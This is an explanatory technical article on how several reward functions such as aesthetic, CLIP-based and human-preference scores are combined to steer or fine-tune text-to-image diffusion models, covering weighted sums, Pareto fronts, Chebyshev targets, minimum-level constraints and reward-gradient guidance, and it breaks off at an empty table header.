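# Combining several reward functions while a diffusion model generates an image

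## How diffusion models make images and how rewards score them

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps, producing an image that follows a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, an openly available model used in many of the field's experiments, was trained on a vast and largely uncurated collection of captioned web images, and its output resembles that collection. The images vary in visual appeal, and many leave out something the prompt mentions. Developers can improve them with reward functions, which are programs or trained models that give a finished image a numerical score for a quality such as beauty or fidelity to the prompt. They can retrain the diffusion model until its images score well, or leave it unchanged and use the rewards to steer it as it generates each image. Steering towards several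 rewards at once raises additional problems, but the methods for doing so all build on those for a single reward.

### Removing noise step by step

Training starts from real images and spoils them. If x_0 is an image, then t steps of added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) give

x_t = √A_t · x_0 + √(1 − A_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and A_t measures how much of the original signal survives. A_t falls from close to 1 at the first step to close to 0 at step T, when practically nothing of the image remains. The network sees many such spoiled images, each with its caption, and learns to estimate the noise in them.

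Generation runs the other way, from pure noise x_T down to a finished image x_0. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, write each denoising step as a Gaussian distribution:

p(x_{t−1} | x_t) = Normal(μ(x_t, t), σ_t² I)

At each step, the network computes the mean μ, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise whose variance σ_t² is set by the noise schedule. Because the noise is random, two runs from the same x_t can end in different images. A sampler can therefore steer the result by shifting the mean, or by drawing several candidates and keeping the promising ones. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

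What the network has learned amounts to an estimate of the *score*, ∇ log p_t(x_t), the gradient of the log density of noisy images at step t. (The word has nothing to do with reward scores.) The score points in the direction in which a small change makes the noisy image more plausible fastest. It also yields a guess at the finished picture, through a result from statistics known as Tweedie's formula:

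x̂_0(x_t) = (x_t + (1 − A_t) · ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / √A_t

This is the clean-image estimate. It is an average over all the finished images that x_t could still become, so it is sharp near the end of a run and blurry near the start. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to end up black or white, its early estimate is grey, a value it would not have in any finished image. The mean μ is a weighted average of x_t and this estimate, so each denoising step moves part of the way towards the current estimate.

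Many newer generators are flow models. They learn a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move towards a finished one. The usual sampler follows this velocity without adding fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the final image. Extrapolating the current velocity to the end still gives an estimate of the clean image, but a steering method that relies on random steps must first add some randomness back to the sampler.

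### Seven reward functions

The simplest reward in common use, JPEG compressibility, requires no learning. It is the negative of the image's file size after JPEG compression, so smaller files score higher. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) chose it in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* because captions rarely mention file size, so users can't get a small file by prompting for one.

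Four other rewards build on CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from 400 million captioned images. One network turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for text, and training pushed the vectors of matching pairs to point the same way. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, compare the two vectors directly:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

The cosines mostly fall between 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 gives a range of roughly 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues designed the score to grade captions for a given image, but researchers in image generation use it to grade images for a given caption. In a test with pairs of captions, one true and one with a wrong noun ("bicycle" for "motorcycle"), the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time.

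The LAION aesthetic score ignores the prompt. Black and colleagues describe it as a linear model on top of CLIP's image vectors, fitted to human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks, and when they trained a generator on this score, its images of animals changed from naturalistic pictures to drawings. VILA also ignores the prompt. Ke, Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a network first on general captioned images and then on comments from a photography site, and fitted a small adapter to human ratings. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector for the words "good image". Because the adapter learned only which of two images people rated higher, a score means little by itself.

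PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from people choosing between images made for the same prompt. All three fit essentially the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers image a to image b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The three models differ mainly in whose choices they were trained on. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used choices recorded in a purpose-built web app, from users who had written the prompts themselves. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used the choices of 57 hired contractors, who saw images from nine generators as well as real photographs. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also used trained annotators, but replaced CLIP with BLIP, a network that mixes image and text features before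 scoring them.

People disagree about which images they prefer, which limits how accurate such models can be. On Wu and colleagues' test set, one person's choice matched another's 78.1% of the time. HPSv2 matched people's choices 83.3% of the time because it had learned something closer to average taste. Kirstain and colleagues report 70.5% accuracy for PickScore on their own data and 68.0% for human experts, though the experts did not know what the user had in mind. They also found that PickScore sometimes favours a prettier image over a more faithful one.

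| Reward function | Input | Learned from | Usual range | Usable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | image | 176,000 ratings | 1 to 10 in principle, about 5.5 to 8 in practice | yes |
| CLIPScore | image and prompt | 400 million captioned images | 0 to 1 | yes |
| PickScore | image and prompt | 583,747 choices by app users | about 0.22 to 0.26 | yes |
| HPSv2 | image and prompt | 645,090 choices by contractors | about 23 to 28 (averages per generator) | yes |
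| ImageReward | image and prompt | 136,892 expert comparisons, less a small test set | about −1.2 to 0.3 (averages per generator) | yes |
| VILA | image | 650 million captioned images, then photo comments and ratings | a cosine, so within −1 to 1 | yes |
| JPEG compressibility | image | nothing | below 0, depending on resolution | no |

The practical ranges for the aesthetic score and PickScore come from the plots in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025), whose experiments mostly use Stable Diffusion v1.5. Units vary between papers. PickScore and HPSv2 appear both as raw cosines and multiplied by about 100, and some authors leave out CLIPScore's factor of 2.5. The rewards also differ in spread, which becomes a problem when they are combined in a weighted sum.

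The last column refers to a gradient, which gives the change to each pixel that would raise the score fastest. Rewards computed by neural networks have one. JPEG file size changes in jumps because compression involves rounding, so Kim and colleagues had to train a differentiable approximation of it.

### Newer reward models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly built reward models on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, is built on the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL and was trained on about 1.3 million preference pairs. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared HPSv3 with older reward models on images that each came with one true and one false caption, so guessing would score 50%. On a test of spatial relations, HPSv3 scored 85.9%, while ImageReward,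 PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 50% and 52%. On one of two counting tests, HPSv3 scored 62.7% and the other three between 52% and 57%.

Qwen2.5-VL did better before any preference training, scoring 97.0% and 70.5%, so learning human preferences had damaged the model's ability to read an image. Su and colleagues attribute this to the data, since a model can predict most human choices from style alone. They added training pairs that share one image and differ in the prompt. The resulting reward model guided image generation from difficult compositional prompts better than HPSv3 did, with about a sixth of the preference pairs.

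Other recent work splits the judgement into parts. VisionReward learns several dimensions of preference separately, and SpatialReward checks how objects are positioned relative to each other. *Getting Space Right* (2026) uses AI agents for the same check, while *RubricRM* (2026) uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that vary from case to case. RewardDance (2025) studies the scaling of reward models, and *DiT-Reward* (2026) builds a reward model on the internal representations of image generators. Older reward models are still in use. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a training recipe that uses PickScore alongside a new model based on about 5 million public votes, with separate terms for missing content, unwanted additions and attempts to game the reward.

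### The target for one reward

Maximising a reward alone would produce only the few highest-scoring images, however odd they look. The usual remedy is to penalise the new distribution of images for its KL divergence from the base model, the generator before any alignment to rewards. To calculate this divergence, one draws images from the new distribution, divides each image's likelihood under that distribution by its likelihood under the base model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and grows as the new one favours images that the base model would rarely make.

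With p_base for the base model's distribution over finished images, the task is to find the distribution p that maximises

E_p[r(x)] − alpha · KL(p ‖ p_base)

where the first term is the expected reward and alpha sets the strength of the pull towards the base model. To solve it, define

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x) / alpha) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = alpha · log(p*(x) / p_base(x)) + alpha · log Z. Substituting this for the reward makes p_base cancel, and the objective becomes

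alpha · log Z − alpha · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the solution. This reward-tilted distribution is the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(reward / alpha).

Suppose a base model makes a plain picture 90% of the time and a striking one 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for the plain picture and 1 for the striking one. At alpha = 0.5, the weight of the striking picture grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share rises to 45%. At alpha = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the share is 99.96%. A picture the base model never makes keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

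Published settings tilt the distribution far more strongly than this. Kim and colleagues use alpha = 0.01 for the aesthetic score and 0.0001 for PickScore because the two scores have different scales. At these settings, one extra aesthetic point, or an extra 0.01 on PickScore, multiplies an image's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰.

### Why nobody can sample from it directly

The formula for p* gives only relative probabilities, and even these take a lot of computation because, as Kim and colleagues point out, evaluating p_base for a single image requires a full run of a differential equation. One could instead generate a large batch from the base model and pick from it with probabilities proportional to exp(r / alpha). But with factors like e¹⁰⁰, the highest-reward image in the batch gets nearly all the weight, and a batch of realistic size may contain no images typical of p*.

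The alternative is to tilt every denoising step, and here the difficulty is one of timing. Rewards judge finished images, while the sampler has to make its decisions on noisy ones. Jain and colleagues give the exact rule. Each candidate x_{t−1} should have its usual probability multiplied by exp(V(x_{t−1}) / alpha), where V is the value of a noisy image:

V(x_t) = alpha · log E[exp(r(x_0) / alpha) | x_t]

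The expectation is over all the ways the base model might finish the image, so computing V properly requires finishing each candidate many times at every step.

Most samplers therefore replace V with r(x̂_0(x_t)), the reward of the clean-image estimate. This introduces two errors. First, it replaces the exponential average with a plain one, which undervalues a noisy image that has a small chance of earning a high reward. In the example above, at alpha = 0.1, the starting noise has a value of 0.77, but the plain average of the rewards is 0.1. Second, it scores one averaged image instead of averaging the scores of many possible images, and the averaged image may be a blur unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

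Both errors are worst at the start of a run, before the layout of the picture is settled. Jain and colleagues checked the estimate on a simple two-dimensional distribution and found it fairly accurate at low noise and essentially random at the highest noise levels. Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward scores of clean-image estimates over 40 denoising steps. All the scores were low for the first 15 steps, and good and bad images had distinguishable scores only after about 30. Their plot covers different starting seeds for a single prompt, so the exact step numbers deserve little weight.

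### Retraining the model or steering it

Fine-tuning avoids the problem at sampling time by training the network on the reward beforehand. Black and colleagues treat denoising as a chain of decisions. They generate images, score them, and adjust the network so that the steps leading to high scores become more likely. This requires only reward queries, which are single evaluations of the reward on an image. When the reward has a gradient, a developer can also pass it back through the denoising steps to update the network's weights, as *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes. The resulting aligned model generates images at the ordinary speed, but it is optimized only for the reward or mixture of rewards used in its training.

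Steering at sampling time doesn't change the model's weights, so a user can change the reward from one image to the next. But it requires extra computation for every image, and early methods gained little from it. Black and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on the prompt "wolf". The base model averaged 5.95 on the LAION aesthetic score, a guidance method based on the clean-image estimate reached 6.14, and fine-tuning with 20,000 reward queries reached 6.63. Guidance took almost two minutes per image, while the fine-tuned model took four seconds. The comparison used only one prompt with 50 samples, and later samplers do much better, but it shows why fine-tuning looked stronger in 2023.

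Optimising for a reward characteristically fails through over-optimisation, in which the reward score rises while the quality it stands for, or the variety of the images, gets worse. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a given number of animals. A vision-language model described each image in words, and the reward was higher the closer the description was to the prompt. The generator learned to add writing to its images instead of drawing the right number of animals. In one case, it produced a picture of eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which the vision-language model treated as evidence of six.

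Loss of variety is harder to spot, because each image may look fine by itself. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) describes generators that drift towards similar high-reward images. Kim and colleagues found that a KL penalty during fine-tuning often failed to prevent this, even though its ideal solution is the reward-tilted distribution p* with all its variety. Fine-tuning in effect minimises KL(p ‖ p*), which heavily penalises generating images that are improbable under p* but only lightly penalises leaving out a whole group of images that p* includes. On a toy distribution with several clusters, their fine-tuned models missed some clusters altogether.

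## How several rewards become one target

Most methods handle several rewards by adding them up. The user gives each reward r_i a weight w_i, and the weighted sum

r_w(x) = w_1 · r_1(x) + w_2 · r_2(x) + … + w_m · r_m(x)

takes the place of the single reward in the reward-tilted distribution. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Any sampler built for one reward can then work with many. The drawback is that an image that is fairly good in every respect can have the same total as one that is excellent in one respect and poor in another.

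### One tilt per reward

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the target becomes

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(w_1 r_1(x) / alpha) · … · exp(w_m r_m(x) / alpha) / Z

Each reward contributes its own exponential tilt. Suppose a base model makes three images with equal probability, and the two rewards are appeal and prompt match. Image A, a striking picture of the wrong thing, scores (2, 0), and image B, a dull picture of the right thing, scores (0, 2). Image C is fairly good at both and scores (0.9, 0.9). At equal weights and alpha = 0.5, A gets a factor of e² from appeal and 1 from prompt match, and B gets the reverse. C gets e^0.9 from each reward, or e^1.8 in total. Dividing each image's total factor by the sum of all three gives probabilities of about 0.355 for A, 0.355 for B and 0.290 for C.

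The formula depends on the weights and alpha only through the ratios w_i / alpha, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving alpha. Fixing the sum of the weights at 1 removes this overlap. The weights then determine how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. At 0.6 for appeal and 0.4 for prompt match, one point of appeal makes up for one and a half points of prompt match, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.500, 0.225 and 0.275. Alpha determines how strongly the rewards as a whole shift the probabilities. At equal weights and alpha = 0.1, A and B rise to about 0.422 each and C falls to 0.155. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set both the weights, which add up to 1, and a separate number that divides alpha.

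Because the weights share a fixed total, each added reward weakens the others. If a user goes from two equally weighted rewards to four, the push towards each one is halved, unless the user also halves alpha.

The exponential form depends on using KL divergence as the penalty. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that no measure of distance is the single natural choice, and that other measures lead to other targets.

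The factorisation also applies only to finished images. At a noisy step, a sampler needs the value V, which averages over all the images that might still emerge, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. In the example, the value of the starting noise at alpha = 0.5 is 0.97. Adding separate terms for the two weighted rewards gives 1.29, which is too high because image A raises the appeal term and image B raises the prompt term, but a single run can't produce both. The sum would be correct if the rewards were statistically independent given the noisy image. *MIRO* (2025), which describes an image generator trained with reward levels as an extra input, relies on such an assumption to split its guidance into one term per reward. Cheng and colleagues instead replace the exponential average with a plain one, which makes the terms additive but introduces an approximation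 error that grows as alpha shrinks.

### Matching the scales

Weights mean little until the rewards vary by similar amounts. In the trade-off plot that Kim and colleagues give for two rewards, the aesthetic axis runs from 5 to 8 and the CLIPScore axis from 0.2 to 0.4. In a plain half-and-half sum over those ranges, the aesthetic score would vary fifteen times as much as CLIPScore, and the sampler would in effect pursue appeal alone. Kim and colleagues use

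w · aesthetic score + (1 − w) · 20 · CLIPScore

which stretches a CLIPScore range of 0.2 to 4 points, against 3 for the aesthetic score.

Cheng and colleagues leave ImageReward as it is, rescale VILA scores from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −2 to 2 by the rule 4r − 2, and subtract 19 from PickScore. Only the 4 affects the target. Subtracting a constant from a reward multiplies every image's relative probability by the same factor, which Z cancels, so the −2 and the −19 only make the scores easier to compare by eye. A reward's influence on the target depends on the spread of its scores. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which describes a training method, divides PickScore by 26 to bring it into the range from 0 to 1 before adding it to other rewards at equal weight. Scores of 22 and 26, roughly the ends of the practical range, then become 0.85 and 1, so the reward fills only a small part of its new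 scale.

A more systematic approach is to measure each reward's spread. In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) normalised each reward's scores using their average and standard deviation over several batches of images. But a sampler chooses among possible images for one prompt, so a standard deviation over many prompts is not quite the right measure. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores and the highest score differed from prompt to prompt. No single conversion factor can therefore match the reward scales for every prompt. If a reward barely varies across the images for a prompt, it has little influence there, whatever its weight.

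Even when rewards are on the same scale, equal weights may not improve them equally, because some rewards are easier to raise than others. When Khalafi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on several normalised rewards with equal weights, the model overfitted to one of them and neglected HPS, a human preference score from the same family as HPSv2. *POCA* (2026), which deals with images that contain written text, reports training with equal weights on text legibility, CLIP similarity and HPS, after which the model did well only on HPS. How much a reward improves under equal weights therefore depends on which other rewards it is combined with. Both results come from training, but anyone combining rewards during sampling has the same reason to check each one separately.

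### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

The best way to weight several rewards depends partly on taste, but some images are worse than others under any weighting. One image *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. An image is Pareto optimal if no available image dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such images. A, B and C are all on the front because each scores higher than each of the others on some reward. An image with scores (0.8, 0.5) would not be, because C dominates it. Ba and colleagues count only images that people would find acceptable. Otherwise, images that score well because of a flaw in a reward model could define the front.

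The same definitions apply to average scores. A researcher runs a sampler at several weights, averages the scores at each weight, and plots each set of averages as a point. Kim and colleagues did this with seven values of w between 0 and 1. The work grows quickly with the number of rewards. In steps of 0.1, two rewards have 11 possible weightings, three have 66, and four have 286.

Researchers compare fronts by their hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two rewards, the hypervolume is an area. If the reference point is (−1, −1), image A dominates a rectangle 3 wide and 1 high, and image B dominates a rectangle 1 wide and 3 high. The rectangles overlap in a square of area 1, so together they cover 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Image C adds a square of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that neither rectangle covers, so the hypervolume of all three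 images is 5.81.

Hypervolume depends on the reference point and on the units of the rewards. With the reference point at (0, 0), A and B cover no area, and C accounts for the whole hypervolume of 0.81. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026), which uses hypervolume to compare samplers, plots values of about 325 to 500 for the aesthetic score with compressibility, and values below 0.2 for the aesthetic score with PickScore. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only when they use the same pair of rewards and the same reference point.

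### Dents in the front

Although C is on the front, no choice of weights gives it the highest total. With weight w on appeal, A totals 2w, B totals 2(1 − w), and C always totals 0.9. For any w, at least one of A and B totals 1 or more. On a plot of the two scores, the straight line from A to B passes through (1, 1), and C lies just inside it, where the front dents inwards. Maximising a weighted sum means moving a straight line outwards until it touches the last image, and the line always passes C before it reaches that image. If C had scored (1.1, 1.1), it would have won for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

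Unlike a maximiser, a sampler leaves some probability on every image that the base model can make. However, no combination of weights and alpha raises C's probability above the one third it had in the base model, and a strong tilt nearly eliminates it. At equal weights and alpha = 0.01, C appears about once in 44,000 images.

Average scores do not show any of this. The table lists the probability of each image under two targets. One uses the equally weighted sum of the image's two scores as its reward, and the other uses the lower score.

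| Target | alpha | A (2, 0) | B (0, 2) | C (0.9, 0.9) | Average of each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.97 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 | 0.97 |
| Weighted sum | 0.1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.98 |
| Lower score | 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.752 | 0.92 |
| Lower score | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.90 |

At alpha = 0.5, the weighted sum averages about 0.97 for both appeal and prompt match, but 71% of the images score zero on one of the two. The lower-score target produces a balanced image three times out of four, though its averages are worse. The dent also wouldn't appear in a plot of average scores, because an even mixture of A and B averages (1, 1), which beats C on both rewards.

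In some fields, the mixture is the better choice. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) studies wireless networks in which interference prevents any single power allocation from serving every user well. Alternating between allocations gives each user an adequate rate over time. Someone who asks for a picture usually can't average in this way, because each picture has to be both striking and of the right thing.

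The *joint domination rate*, defined by Ba and colleagues, avoids the problem by measuring the proportion of generated images that beat a baseline image on all the rewards. Their training method, which aims at a separate Pareto front for each prompt, reached 48% on two rewards and 17% on four. If gains on each reward were independent coin flips, the rates would be 25% and 6%. The method does better than chance, but most of its images still fail to improve on at least one of the four rewards.

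### Targeting the worst reward

The lower-score target is a simple case of *Chebyshev scalarisation*, also spelled Tchebycheff. The user names an ideal score z_i for each reward, and the combined reward is minus the largest weighted shortfall from it:

r(x) = −max over i of w_i · (z_i − r_i(x))

With the ideal at (2, 2) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 1 for both A and B and 0.55 for C, so C wins. C still wins for any weight on appeal between about 0.36 and 0.64. Outside that range A or B wins, so changing the weights still moves the result along the front. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) notes that the Chebyshev form can recover Pareto-optimal points that a weighted sum misses. It also describes targets between the two, which measure the shortfalls with a p-norm. Setting p = 1 gives the weighted sum, and p =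 ∞ gives the Chebyshev form.

Chebyshev targets have two practical drawbacks. One is that they depend on each reward's zero point. Adding 1 to every prompt-match score in the example leaves the weighted-sum target unchanged, but the lower scores of A, B and C become 1, 0 and 0.9, so A overtakes C. Similarly, the 19 that Cheng and colleagues subtract from PickScore has no effect on a weighted-sum target, but in a Chebyshev target such a constant would determine which scores on two rewards count as equally good. It has no obvious right value, because the zero points of learned preference scores are arbitrary.

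The other cost falls on samplers that follow gradients. The combined reward depends only on whichever reward is currently worst, so its gradient jumps when two rewards tie for that place, as *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) points out. A smooth version avoids the jump. With rewards scaled so that 1 is ideal, *DPRM* (2026) uses

r(x) = 1 − s · log Σ_i exp(w_i · (1 − r_i(x)) / s)

plus a small weighted sum to break ties. As the smoothing strength s falls towards zero, this approaches the worst-reward target. Too much smoothing brings back the original problem. If one halves the scores in the example so that 1 is ideal, C leads A by 0.225 without smoothing, by 0.156 at s = 0.1 and by only 0.006 at s = 1.

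Evidence that these targets help image samplers is scarce. The crystal study concerns materials, and *DPRM* applies its formula to scientific tasks with discrete diffusion models. *Learning Where to Steer* tested the weighted sum and three Chebyshev variants on standard optimisation problems. Steering improved the chosen objective under all four, even where jumps in the gradient meant that the method's theoretical guarantee did not apply. The closest work on images, *Composition of Pretrained Diffusion Models* (Blohm and Garg, 2026), combines models rather than rewards. It defines logical operators for joining the models and tests them on Stable Diffusion.

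### Setting minimum levels

A user may find it easier to name an acceptable score for each reward than to choose weights. Khalafi and colleagues look for the distribution closest to the base model whose average on each reward r_i is at least b_i:

minimise KL(p ‖ p_base), subject to E_p[r_i(x)] ≥ b_i for every i

Their solution has a familiar form:

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(c_1 r_1(x) + … + c_m r_m(x)) / Z

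This is the tilted distribution for a weighted sum, with c_i in place of w_i / alpha. The minimum levels determine both the relative weights of the rewards and the overall strength of the tilt. Training raises each multiplier c_i while its reward's average is below the minimum level and lowers it, but never below zero, while the average is above that level. A reward that meets its level without help gets a multiplier of zero.

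The result also shows that weighted sums are enough when the goal is to meet minimum averages. If some distribution exceeds all the minimums, a weighted-sum tilt meets them with the smallest possible departure from the base model. Dents in the front are a problem only for someone who cares about individual images, and minimum averages don't help that person either. In the three-image example, requiring both averages to reach 0.95 changes nothing, because the base model already averages 0.97 on each.

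Minimum averages prevented the neglect that equal weights had caused. When Khalafi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on several preference and aesthetic rewards, the version with minimum averages raised all of them by the desired amount, including HPS, and stayed closer to the base model. They also combined MPS, a learned preference score, with penalties on garish colour and contrast. The model trained with equal weights satisfied the penalties but its MPS fell, while the one trained with minimum averages came close to meeting every requirement. These results come from fine-tuning, and Khalafi and colleagues leave combining their approach with sampling-time methods for later work. Hadou and colleagues adjust the multipliers during sampling, but their tests cover Gaussian mixtures, wireless networks and investment portfolios.

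A stricter rule requires every image to reach the minimum on each reward. The target is then the base model's distribution restricted to images that meet every minimum. With minimums of 0.5 on both rewards, only C qualifies. With minimums of 1, nothing does, so the target doesn't exist. One can sample from such a target by generating images and discarding those that fail, but this quickly becomes wasteful as rewards are added. If each of four independent rewards has its minimum at the base model's median, only one image in 16 passes.

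Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, apply a floor of this kind while sampling images. They want to give a user four images for a prompt, all of them good and no two alike. They reject a weighted sum of reward and diversity because enough variety in the batch could offset a bad image. Their ideal target requires each image to clear a reward floor and the batch to clear a diversity cutoff. Their sampler, SatisDive, replaces these strict conditions with smooth penalties. It sets the reward floor a fixed tolerance below the best image in the batch and pushes hardest on the images that fall short.

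Zhai and colleagues tested SatisDive against FK steering, which repeatedly copies promising candidates and drops weak ones. At equal diversity, the worst of SatisDive's four images scored up to 0.43 higher on HPSv3 with the generator FLUX.1-dev, and up to 0.70 higher on ImageReward with SANA-1.6B. The smooth penalties do not guarantee that every image reaches the floor. When they set the floor at the base model's median score, so that half of the base model's images passed, 55% of SatisDive's images passed on FLUX and up to 74% on SANA. The method sets a floor for only one reward, and Zhai and colleagues leave floors for several rewards to future work.

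*MIRO* trains its generator on images labelled with their reward scores, so a user can request a level for each reward directly. The method can't steer an existing model, because the model must be trained with these scores from the start.

### When rewards conflict

The relationship between the rewards determines how much the choice of target matters. If two rewards agree perfectly, one image can be best on both, and their weights add up. If one is the exact opposite of the other, every image is on the Pareto front, and equal weights cancel, leaving the base model unchanged. JPEG compressibility and VILA come close to opposition, because smooth images compress to smaller files while VILA gives higher scores to fine detail. Cheng and colleagues chose the pair as a hard test.

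Most pairs of rewards conflict only partly, and how much they conflict depends on how far the image has already been optimized. Ba and colleagues argue that rewards conflict mainly near the Pareto front. A mediocre image can often improve on every reward, but an image close to the best achievable can usually improve on one only by getting worse on another. Cheng and colleagues' results with ImageReward and VILA fit this description. The base model scored −0.22 on ImageReward and −0.14 on rescaled VILA. Fine-tuning on ImageReward alone raised the ImageReward score to 0.41 and left VILA almost unchanged, at −0.17. Fine-tuning on VILA alone raised the VILA score to 0.47 and left ImageReward at −0.19. Fine-tuning on an equal mixture gave 0.34 on ImageReward and 0.14 on VILA, both better than the base model but lower than fine-tuning on that reward alone.

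Ba and colleagues also trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone and tracked three other rewards. After 200 steps, CLIP similarity had risen by 3.4%, while two human preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP similarity was up 7.3%, while HPS and HP were down 2.8% and 4.4%. They present this as an intrinsic conflict between the rewards, but the experiment can't quite establish one. The preference scores may have fallen because training on a single reward had begun to damage the images, and other images might have scored well on all the rewards.

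The remaining reward, ICT, rose by 6.2% alongside CLIP similarity, as expected, since both measure how well an image fits its text. Such overlap changes the effective weights. A user who combines CLIPScore with PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward at equal weights may intend to balance four qualities, but up to three quarters of the total weight goes towards whatever the three preference models have in common.

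## Steering with reward gradients and changing weights

Once the user has chosen a weighted sum of the rewards, reward guidance is the most direct way to steer the image towards a higher score. At each denoising step, the sampler predicts the finished image, computes how to change the noisy image to raise the prediction's score, and makes a small change in that direction. This works only for rewards that have gradients.

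### One guided step

A guided step from x_t to x_{t−1} goes as follows.

1. The network takes in x_t and returns the ordinary mean μ and the clean-image estimate x̂_0(x_t).
2. The decoder turns the estimate into pixels, and each reward function scores them.
3. Each reward function also returns a gradient over the pixels. The sampler multiplies each gradient by its weight w_i and adds up the results.
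4. Backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer in reverse) carries this sum back through the decoder and the network. The outcome is the change to x_t that would raise the predicted weighted sum fastest.
5. The sampler shifts the mean in that direction and adds fresh noise as usual:

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t, t) + (σ_t² / alpha) · ∇ Σ_i w_i r_i(x̂_0(x_t)) + σ_t · ε

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass through the generator is enough for any number of rewards.

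The factor σ_t² / alpha follows from the exact rule for tilting a step, which multiplies the probability of each candidate by exp(V / alpha), where V is the value of a noisy image. Over a short distance, V is nearly a straight line with some slope g. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(g·x / alpha) and completing the square gives

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² + g·x / alpha = −(x − μ − σ²g / alpha)² / 2σ² + constant

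so the curve keeps its width and its mean moves by σ²g / alpha. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, derive the shift in this way for a general diffusion model.

The straight-line approximation is good only for small shifts. With σ² = 0.01 and a slope of 2, the mean moves by two standard deviations at alpha = 0.1 and by twenty at alpha = 0.01. Many samplers replace σ_t² / alpha with a strength tuned by hand. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) steers towards a weighted sum of the aesthetic score and PickScore, with a strength of 0.2 in most experiments. With a hand-tuned strength, the user can adjust the steering but no longer knows which tilted distribution the sampler is targeting.

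Step 2 introduces a second approximation by using the reward of the clean-image estimate in place of V. This approximation is least accurate early in a run, when the estimate is still blurry. Xie and Gong (2024), in *DyMO*, warn that applying a preference reward to these early estimates gives inaccurate feedback and can accidentally change the layout. Blur also affects rewards unequally. For example, a blurry estimate compresses well but shows little of what the prompt asked for. The balance between rewards in the early steps can therefore differ from the balance the user's weights specify.

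Carrying the gradient back through the network in step 4 may also help keep images realistic. Wang and colleagues study an idealised case in which all real images lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. They prove that passing the gradient back through an ideal denoiser removes every part of it that points out of the subspace. Real images don't lie in a flat subspace, so the proof offers a possible explanation for why guided images often stay plausible but doesn't guarantee that they will.

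### Why guidance misses the tilted distribution

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that guidance doesn't sample the reward-tilted distribution correctly even when it scores finished images instead of a blur. They study guidance that draws k of the finished images x_t could become, averages exp(reward / alpha) over them, and follows the gradient of the average's logarithm. This would be exact with infinitely many draws, but in practice k is small because every draw takes computation.

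The paper works out the result for a case simple enough to solve. The base model produces numbers from a bell curve, and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The exact tilted distribution is a narrower bell curve with a mean closer to a. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare this distribution with the result of guidance that uses one draw per step.

| Base variance divided by alpha | Mean's move towards a: exact | Mean's move towards a: guidance | Variance left: exact | Variance left: guidance |
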